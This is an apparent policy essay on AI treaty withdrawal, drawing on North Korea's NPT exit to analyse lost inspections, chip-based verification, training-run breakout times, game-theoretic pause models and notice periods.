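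In the latest statement, on 18 November, the agency's current director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. He added that the old reactor was probably still running and that a newer light-water reactor had been operating since April (AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026)). Grossi can date construction to within weeks but cannot measure how much the plant produces. In April he said that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026).

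### What would survive at a data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates what a state can learn about another on its own, through satellites and spying, from what it can learn only with the other's cooperation. Expelling inspectors cuts off most of the information that requires cooperation. For AI that would be a heavy loss, because the most important facts can be learned only that way.

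The simplest way to track where chips are is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that governments could start doing this immediately. This monitoring stops when the inspectors leave, but outsiders would keep the last count, which would be fairly recent with the 90-day updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

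Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key to prove its identity. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could in principle keep working after inspectors were expelled, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering, and the government would have to leave them connected. If they all went offline, other states would know that something had changed but not where the chips were. Outsiders would also still have sales records from chipmakers abroad, though these would be nearly useless against a country that makes its own chips.

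Power use is what outsiders can still monitor best. Harack and colleagues say that states can broadly track each other's investment in computing and electricity without any help, and expelling inspectors doesn't hide a very large data centre. But a busy data centre gives off heat whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a banned model, and a government that had just expelled inspectors would presumably say that it was serving customers. Measuring the power draw of individual chips might help to tell the two apart, but this requires equipment inside the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that even with such measurements, it would be difficult to tell if the government wants to mislead, unless inspectors have had some access to the code.

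The most important thing to check under an AI agreement is what the chips are computing, but almost no way of checking it works once inspectors are gone. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and check that the results match. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a slow link to the outside, which is enough for sending text to users but too slow for many groups to train one model together. A third option is to put a secure processor beside each chip to check its activity, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The first two methods require continuing access. The third might remain in place for a while, but whether hardware can make a state keep its promises after it has left the agreement is a separate problem.

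Formal interviews with research staff end with the inspections because they need the host's permission, but whistleblowers can still come forward without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both as likely to be effective and useful for checking many different claims. Whistleblowers could be the best remaining source on what a data centre is doing, but they are slow and unpredictable, and a government heading for breakout would watch its researchers closely. Little reliable information of this kind came out of North Korea. More would probably leak from a country with a large commercial AI industry, but other governments should not count on a leak in the first week.

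Much of this monitoring does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The most recent work, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), is no more confident. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It also says that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and talks with governments and companies.

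### Lost hours

A gap in AI monitoring would also be harder to repair afterwards than a gap in nuclear monitoring. Under one proposed method, compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips do, inspectors check the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned training run. Once the inspectors are gone, none of the chip-hours can be accounted for this way. A declared site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about six hours.

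Nuclear inspectors who return to a site can still measure the material there, but they can permanently lose part of its history. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the fuel's past. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the country's 1992 report, even with full cooperation. Inspectors returning to a data centre might find the same chips in the same racks and have no way to tell what the chips had computed, unless the owner had kept honest logs.

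### Should expelling inspectors count as a breach?

North Korea's actions in December 2002 already breached its safeguards agreement. ElBaradei had warned the country in writing that removing seals or cameras would do so. But the consequences came slowly. On 6 January the Board resolved that North Korea would be in "further non-compliance" unless it let the agency resume its work, and asked ElBaradei to report back urgently but set no date, according to USINFO (2003). The Board found North Korea in further non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February, 43 days after the inspectors had left and a month after North Korea announced its exit.

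An AI agreement could state in advance that the loss of monitoring is a serious breach in itself, and that other members may then stop chip deliveries without first proving that secret training is under way. This seems sensible, because they would lose access to that proof along with the inspectors.

Treating the expulsion of inspectors as notice of withdrawal is more doubtful, because it would reward the state by beginning the countdown to its release from its obligations. It would be better to let the other members start preparing for the state's exit while keeping the state bound until it gives formal notice.

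The first argument against any automatic rule is that equipment fails. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 data centres remotely, and each loses its connection for a day once every two years. That makes 100 outages a year. If a real expulsion happens once in twenty years, there are 2,000 false alarms for each one. Applying the rule only when every site in a country loses its connection would remove nearly all the false alarms, because ten independent sites would almost never fail on the same day. But a national power cut or a war could still take every site offline.

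After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost access to Iran's enriched uranium. A document of the agency's Board (IAEA, 2026) records that the loss of access had lasted nearly a year and treats it as a compliance issue. Iran had not announced that it was leaving the NPT, so a rule that equated lost access with withdrawal would have wrongly counted Iran as having left.

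Governments can also have honest disputes about access, because they use AI chips for military and intelligence work and have reasons to keep foreigners out of some rooms. North Korea presented its case as such a dispute, arguing that the seals and cameras were there to monitor a freeze it had agreed with the United States, and that the freeze was over. The IAEA partly accepted this. It was preparing to move from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards, and wanted time to work out which equipment could be removed. On 21 December it sent North Korea a list of what had to stay, but North Korea cut the seals over the next three days.

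That suggests giving a state a short, fixed time to restore monitoring before the breach takes effect. A government with a broken cable or a real misunderstanding can then let the technicians in. The period would have to be very short if a state could train a dangerous model in days.

A rule triggered only by expulsion would still miss slower obstruction. In 1993 and 1994 North Korea let inspectors stay, but allowed them to do little more than maintain their equipment. By December 1993 Blix was reporting that this no longer gave any meaningful assurance. In September 2008 North Korea had the agency remove its seals from the reprocessing plant, seven months before ending cooperation altogether. A better trigger would be a formal statement by the inspectorate that it can no longer verify compliance. ElBaradei made one on 30 December 2002, while his last two inspectors were still in the country.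 Under an AI agreement that allows military force, the inspectorate's director might be tempted to delay such a statement, knowing it could start a war.

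## How fast could a state that leaves build dangerous AI?

For nuclear weapons, officials measure this speed as breakout time. The term usually covers only the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, starting from the material and equipment it already has.

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024). A former White House official said this was meant to give other governments time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By March 2022, a State Department official estimated that Iran could produce the uranium in as little as one week. Another estimate from that spring was that the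 remaining steps to a weapon would take about a year.

The IAEA has its own benchmark, conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Its safeguards glossary lists 7 to 10 days for a state that starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

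North Korea had spent fuel when it left the NPT, so the IAEA's benchmark would be one to three months. By its own account, North Korea needed about six months just to reprocess the fuel, and its first test came more than three years after it left. The IAEA's figures are short because the agency assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised with substitute materials, and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The figures are close to a worst case, so they are sensible for planning inspections but poor as forecasts.

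### The arithmetic of a training run

For AI, the easiest part of breakout to calculate is the time a training run takes:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The table below assumes that an H100 has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is slightly above the true figure, and runs at 40% utilisation.

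| H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The smaller run is the largest that the MIRI draft would allow, and sixteen H100s is the most that anyone could keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take two years to complete that run, instead of five. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works twice as fast.

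The bottom rows describe real data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the largest site had the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, and that the record has doubled about every seven months. If that trend has continued, the largest site now has the capacity of more than a million. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The original run took 90 to 100 days.

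These times cover only the final run. Developers first prepare data, test methods on smaller models and sometimes have to start again. A state that had done this work in secret before leaving could begin the final run at once, while one that had obeyed the rules might need months to prepare. No one knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The 10^26 column is only an example, set at a hundred times the draft's limit.

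### Which chips are still in the country?

A training run that takes five years on sixteen chips would take seven hours on 100,000. No plausible difference in skill or funding between two governments would matter as much, so a departing state's breakout time depends mainly on the chips it still has.

Iran's breakout time depended on its uranium stock in the same way. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. When Iran diluted or converted its 20% stock under an interim deal, its breakout time grew, although its engineers knew as much as before. A working data centre is like 20% uranium in that most of the slow work is already done.

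A state that already has a dangerous model can start using it, or remove any restrictions the agreement placed on its use, without a training run. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone has such a model, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They thought the models of August 2025 were not clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. Today's models are far stronger, so a draft agreement written now could not rely on that judgement. The state could also improve an old model with further training. Scher and colleagues' draft limits this training to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would reach in seven hours.

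**Chips ready for use.** The table applies directly to this case. The state has the buildings, power and cooling, and its chips were serving customers until the day it left. If inspectors had limited the connections between chips, the state would have to rewire the site before training a large model. Rewiring would take much less time than building a new site.

A state could have **chips but no data centre** if it had kept the chips in storage or if an attack had destroyed the buildings but not the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. xAI's *Our gigafactory* gives the same figure for Colossus, the company's first large site, and says xAI had been told to expect 24 months. xAI then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in 92 days.

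Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, though the fastest figure is a projection by xAI. A gigawatt would supply roughly 770,000 H100s, at the power use given earlier for a site of 100,000. A state in a hurry would not need that many. If it built a site for 100,000 chips in four months and then trained for 29 days, it could finish a 10^26 run about five months after starting construction. But xAI could buy equipment freely, whereas a state under sanctions might struggle to get transformers and cooling units. However, a government that treated the project as a wartime emergency might build faster than any company has so far.

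Scher and colleagues write that if the world decommissioned its existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. It would have to recreate a supply chain in which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Other states would have years to notice and intervene.

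The decade is a judgement, not a calculation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open research question how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. The estimate also depends on removing the factories. A state that surrendered its chips but kept a working chip industry could begin replacing them at once, and China already makes some AI chips. Smuggling could shorten the wait for a state without a chip industry. The MIRI draft would therefore let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no member could build up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. Scher and colleagues do not propose scrapping all chips and factories, because they think monitoring can work and people would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI.

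### Better methods

The MIRI draft assumes, based on a 2024 estimate, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. More recently, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at roughly two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about six, although it uses three in its own calculation of overall progress.

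How quickly training becomes more efficient makes a large difference within a few years. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would take 289 days to train on 10,000 H100s. Two years from now, the same chips would need 72 days if efficiency doubled every year, 32 days if it tripled every year and 8 days if it rose sixfold every year.

This progress may also not follow a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. The apparent yearly progress may therefore have come largely from developers using more compute each year. If so, a cap on training runs would also slow the gains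 from better methods, and a cheat with a few hidden chips would benefit less than the threefold figure suggests.

This is encouraging for an agreement, but the evidence is not firm enough to rely on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that the highest estimate of yearly improvement was sixteen times the lowest. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A departing state that had secretly made a discovery of that size would have a much shorter breakout time than inspectors would estimate from counting its chips.

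### AI that does AI research

AI systems that do the research themselves could also speed up progress. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems design better successors, producing substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A departing state could then take all the chips it had used to serve customers and use them to run AI systems that do research.

It is unclear how soon AI will be able to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts range from 2028 to 2033.

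The pace of progress after that point is just as uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, cites forecasts of the time between AI that automates the engineering work of building AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median estimates run from 9 to 18 months, but the forecasts also give a one-in-ten chance that it would take much longer, more than 3.6 years in one forecast and more than 15.5 years in another.

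A state that left before AI could do research on its own would still depend on its human researchers, but if it left afterwards, extra chips could speed up its research as well as its training runs. A ten-year treaty should not count on the need for human researchers to slow down a state that leaves, especially as a state's best models may be stronger than those outsiders can test.

AI research of this kind would also be hard to police before a state left. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is being used for forbidden research. The chips may look equally busy whether the model is being used for permitted or forbidden work, because the difference is in what people ask it.

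### A pause with a clock

Gan mainly asks how much time countries would have to respond if a rival broke out during a pause. He models two countries that stop improving their AI but continue research on making it safe. The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate the engineering work of building AI systems. The follower is six months behind. Both countries keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months.

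If the follower secretly restarts, it progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader's, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower catches up. If the speed of the follower's own research is constant, its catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the initial gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's full model this speed rises as compute grows and AI improves. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. Because diffusion fades, the follower needs 12 months to erase a lead of six.

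That estimate applies only at the start of the pause. After a year of full compliance, the follower would have more chips waiting and could catch up in 8.61 months. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. Neither country's AI would have improved in the meantime, so anyone comparing their best models would see no change in the lead.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors have to discover the secret advance within this window for the discovery to be of any use. If m is the average number of discoveries per month that a given level of monitoring would produce, and w is the window in months, the chance of catching the cheat in time is

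P(caught) = 1 − e^(−mw)

Gan then gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. With these values, a country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. As the window shrinks, the countries must pay for more monitoring to maintain that chance. But neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, they reach this limit when the window falls to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

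| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

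The last row matters most for the United States and China. A follower with equal compute, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement therefore could not begin at the main monitoring cost Gan uses, but it could at half that cost.

The dates are very uncertain, even though they are given to a decimal place. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, another research group, and writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. When he replaces his assumed risks with the much higher ones in that scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

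Deterrence in this model also leaves a country that does break out with a 68% chance of success, since its chance of being caught in time is only 32%. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Those odds might be tolerable if success brought only a temporary military advantage, but not if one successful breakout could kill everyone.

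The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep piling up during a pause, breakout time shrinks for every state, even those that obey every rule. Capping chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would slow this decline. In Gan's model, freezing total compute would stop it.

Gan studies secret advances, whereas a state that formally withdraws announces that something has changed, which saves other members the time they would have spent on detection. But if the state started work in secret months before it left, it would already have used up part of their response window.

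### When is breakout complete?

North Korea's 2006 nuclear test was a clear sign to other governments that it could make a nuclear device. No equivalent test exists for dangerous AI. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a model met this definition. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is easier to check, but developers crossed it many times before the agreement was drafted, without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues ban activities well short of the point of no return because, they say, it is unclear where that point lies.

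In Gan's analysis, how long cooperation can last depends heavily on how far a secret programme must advance before its lead is decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed. For two countries with equal AI and equal compute, cooperation is never possible if six months is enough. It can last until month 12.4 if the programme needs twelve months, and until month 22.8 if it needs eighteen. In his main example, the follower can overtake the paused leader and still lose the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level first. Whether this counts as a successful breakout depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead.

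Breakout time is also an inexact measure of how fast a state could build a nuclear bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that for Iran it meant the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb, excluding the time to design and build it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the measure was based on Iran using its declared plants, although American officials thought it more likely to use secret ones. Negotiators used breakout time anyway, because it let them turn a political aim into limits on centrifuges and uranium.

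An AI agreement could adopt a similar substitute, such as the time a state would need to complete a training run of 10^26 operations on the chips in its territory. Inspectors could calculate this time from the register of chips, and members could agree on a minimum. However, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, a state that still met the minimum after two years could reach the same capability in a ninth of the time.

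## Is a notice period worth anything if breakout is fast?

A notice period obliges a state to keep obeying a treaty for a set time after announcing its withdrawal. The other members can use that time to bargain with it, inspect its facilities and prepare a response, and the departing government can change its mind. But a state that intends to break out and can do so in a month has little reason to wait out a one-year notice period.

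### What notice is for

Governments sometimes change their minds about leaving during a notice period. In October 2016 South Africa gave a year's notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Four months later a South African court ruled that the notice was unconstitutional, and the government revoked it. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, points out that if the government had refused to revoke the notice, South Africa's withdrawal would have taken effect in October 2017 despite the ruling.

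A notice period can also be slightly too short for a new government to cancel a withdrawal. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020, a year after giving notice, and rejoined a few months later under a new president. If the notice period had been eleven weeks longer, the new president could have cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

The NPT's notice period also had a collective purpose. Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, trace its exit clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground (*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, 2005). The British and American draft of the 1963 treaty listed grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another member or a test by a non-member, and would have let a state that wanted to leave call a conference to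 assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred general wording that would not hint at China, and the negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" and three months' notice.

For the NPT, the negotiators added a requirement that a withdrawing state also notify the Security Council and give its reasons. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, they did this because the Council has the power to deal with threats to peace, and leaving the NPT might be one. They kept the three-month notice period from the test ban treaty, so its length has no obvious connection with how long a state needs to build a bomb.

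### How North Korea counted its days

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, and its withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks in New York, it issued a joint statement with the United States and suspended the withdrawal. *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in *Arms Control Today* that year, welcomed the agreement because it gave more time to bring North Korea back into compliance.

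The three months were therefore useful for bargaining, although the deadline probably worried the United States more than North Korea. They were useless for inspection, because North Korea offered the IAEA no inspections during the notice period. The Security Council called on North Korea to admit inspectors and did nothing more when it refused.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, according to the statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so its exit would take effect on 11 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. ElBaradei replied that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, which meant 10 April. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation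 Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* reported that spring that this was the generally held view, although neither the governments that keep the treaty's official records nor the other members had issued a statement saying so. The April date passed almost unnoticed, according to the Acronym Institute.

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that if North Korea counts the days that passed under its 1993 notice, it must also rely on the reasons it gave then, which were a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the supposed bias of the IAEA's inspectors. The notice did not include North Korea's newer complaint, that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil". The exercise had been over for ten years, and the two allies had never held another under that name. By 2005 far more than three months had passed anyway, so Bunn and Timerbaev cared less about whether the notice had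 been too short than about the reasons, which they judged inadequate in both 1993 and 2003.

The same trick would be worth much more under an AI agreement. A member could give twelve months' notice, suspend it on the last day, and from then on be able to leave overnight. The MIRI draft does not rule this out, but it could with one added sentence saying that a suspended notice is void and that any later notice must run the full twelve months.

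### Three months, four or twelve

Most treaties let members leave after giving notice, and Helfer writes that the notice period is often six months or a year. The period varies more among arms control treaties.

| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, START | 6 months |
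| Nuclear ban treaty, Outer Space Treaty | 12 months |
| MIRI draft for AI | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years |

(START and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, also keeps a departing member bound for as long as it is fighting a war.)

Article XV, paragraph 2, of the MIRI draft copies the NPT's "extraordinary events" wording almost exactly and lengthens the notice to twelve months. The departing state must notify only the agreement's technical body, and does not have to tell the Security Council or give its reasons. It would be better to restore the NPT's requirement to give reasons, because the reasons could help the other members tell a state that fears an outsider from one that has something to hide. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months to give the departing state ample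 time to show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. They also worry that if one country leaves to race for superintelligence, others might follow.

Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a different hypothetical emergency. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

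The MIRI draft's twelve months therefore protect the members who stay from the one that leaves, so a longer period is safer, but Finke's four months protect a member that leaves because of an outsider, so a longer period would be more dangerous. Suppose the outsider starts building a data centre on the day a member gives notice, finishes it in four months, and then trains a model for 29 days. With four months' notice, the member would be free of the agreement when the data centre opened. With twelve, it would still be bound for about seven months after the outsider's model was finished, and would have had to give up its own chips by the time it could leave.

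Which figure is better depends mainly on whether members can stop outsiders from building frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect members to do so, by force if necessary. They estimate that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or even predict an outsider's build-up, but concedes that large-scale monitoring of chips might change this. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

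Leaving out an exit clause might achieve little. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that has no such clause. Helfer classes the attempt as invalid, which means North Korea is still a party, but this has had no visible effect on how it treats its citizens.

A better answer to Finke's emergency might be to let members respond to an outsider together. The conference in the British and American draft of 1963 is a useful model. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit, the members could meet within days and decide whether to stop it or to raise the limit for everyone. A member would then have less reason to leave on its own, and the agreement could keep a longer notice period for other cases.

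### Detection, response and breakout

Other states can stop a breakout only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Gan uses nearly the same condition for a secret breakout during a pause, where the rival responds by restarting its own AI programme. Detection involves several steps, and a government can lose weeks at each. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START that separated them into collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

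A notice period adds to the right-hand side:

detection time + response time < useful notice + breakout time

A day of notice is useful only if monitoring continues and the departing state makes no progress towards the forbidden capability. If either condition fails, the breakout may already have begun.

Suppose breakout takes 30 days, roughly as long as a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, and the other members need 90 days to respond. For simplicity, suppose also that they notice the breakout at once.

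| What the departing state does | Time the others have | Time they need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves without notice and starts at once | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days too late |
| Gives a year's notice and honours it | 395 days | 90 days | 305 days to spare |
| Gives a year's notice, expels inspectors and starts on the first day | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days too late |

In the last case, the state finishes its model with 335 days of notice left. It has broken the agreement, but the other members are no better off than if it had given no notice.

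Notice can still help if the state does not honour the whole year. If the others start preparing on the day they receive notice, they will be ready on day 90. A state that expels the inspectors on day 70 and then starts training would finish on day 100, ten days after the others are ready. In this example, the others need only the first 60 days of notice. The minimum useful notice is the response time minus the breakout time, so it rises as breakout gets faster but cannot exceed the response time. Even if breakout took one day, the others would need only 89 days of notice.

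A notice period helps only if other governments start preparing on its first day. If they spend it hoping the withdrawing state will reconsider, and start preparing only when it expels the inspectors, they gain nothing from the notice.

### Why notice might be worth less for AI

The simplest argument against a notice period is that a state in a hurry will not wait. The period does not physically prevent it from training a model, and 100,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. A government willing to break the agreement could do that on the first day of its notice or earlier, so the period would delay only the least dangerous states.

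Even a state that obeys every rule can use the year of notice to prepare. Finke notes that if AI developers expected an agreement to expire, they could spend the time beforehand getting ready to expand. A departing state could likewise use the notice period to recruit researchers, build power stations and write plans, without training anything forbidden. If this preparation would otherwise have taken three months after exit, the state's breakout time on the last day of notice would be 30 days instead of 120. The other members would still have had a year's warning, but they would have less time to respond after the exit.

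Waiting also gets more dangerous the longer an agreement has lasted. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses an AI Futures Project proposal for a long pause agreed between the United States and China. The "dry tinder" is the chips and ideas for better software that would pile up unused during the pause. A state that broke the agreement could use all the banned software techniques at once and gain a large lead almost instantly. More and more companies and countries would also have enough chips and software to try this.

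In Gan's model, a ten-month delay in discovering the follower's secret programme would be short enough at the start of the pause but too long a year into it.

Under the proposal, called Plan A, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would destroy the data centres. China could then respond so quickly that a notice period would hardly matter. But the plan would require far more of the two governments than the dialogue and incident channel they have agreed to so far, and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

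### Why it might be worth more

A notice period in an AI agreement could also slow breakout, which the NPT's three months never did. The MIRI draft requires the departing state to give up its chips during the year's notice. Breakout time depends mainly on how many chips a state has, so each month in which it gives some up makes a later breakout slower.

Suppose that a state with 100,000 H100s removes them at a steady pace over twelve months. The time it would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP changes as follows:

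| Months of notice served | H100s left | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 3 | 75,000 | 39 days |
| 6 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 9 | 25,000 | 116 days |
| 11 | 8,333 | 347 days |

Soon after the eighth month, the run would take longer than the 90 days that the other members need to respond. From then on, they could stop a breakout even without preparations, provided that they noticed it at once and the state had no large hidden stock of chips. They would reach this point much sooner if the state gave up the largest share of its chips first. If it gave up two-thirds of them in the first two months, the run would already take 87 days.

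Talks during the notice period may persuade a government to stay, and inspections may reveal what it has been doing, but only removing its chips would slow it down if it decided to race. The faster it could break out with a full set of chips, the more there is to gain from removing them.

A state that plans to race will not hand over its chips, so the obligation is a useful test of a leaving state's intentions. A government that is leaving because of the cost of inspections or a change of ruling party can prove that it is not racing by meeting the schedule. If a government misses the first deadline, the other states get a warning months before its exit takes effect.

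Notice can also speed up the response. If a state could lawfully leave at once and keep its chips, the others might spend weeks arguing over whether it had done anything wrong. But during a notice period, expelling inspectors or starting a large training run is plainly a violation. To settle such disputes quickly, the MIRI draft requires a member to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation, and they hope theirs is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. The Council can act only by consensus, however, so one reluctant member could cause delays that cancel out the time saved.

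The case for a notice period seems stronger than the case against it, but only if inspectors are in place and chips start being removed in the first weeks. A bare waiting period would do almost nothing against a fast and determined state. Shortening the response time is a more reliable improvement. If members could respond in 20 days instead of 90, they could stop a 30-day breakout without any advance notice, as long as they detected it promptly, and this wouldn't depend on the departing state's good behaviour.

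### North Korea left plenty of time

North Korea is a poor example of a state that moved too fast for anyone to stop it. It announced its withdrawal publicly, so other governments knew about it at once, and they had almost four years to act before its first nuclear test.

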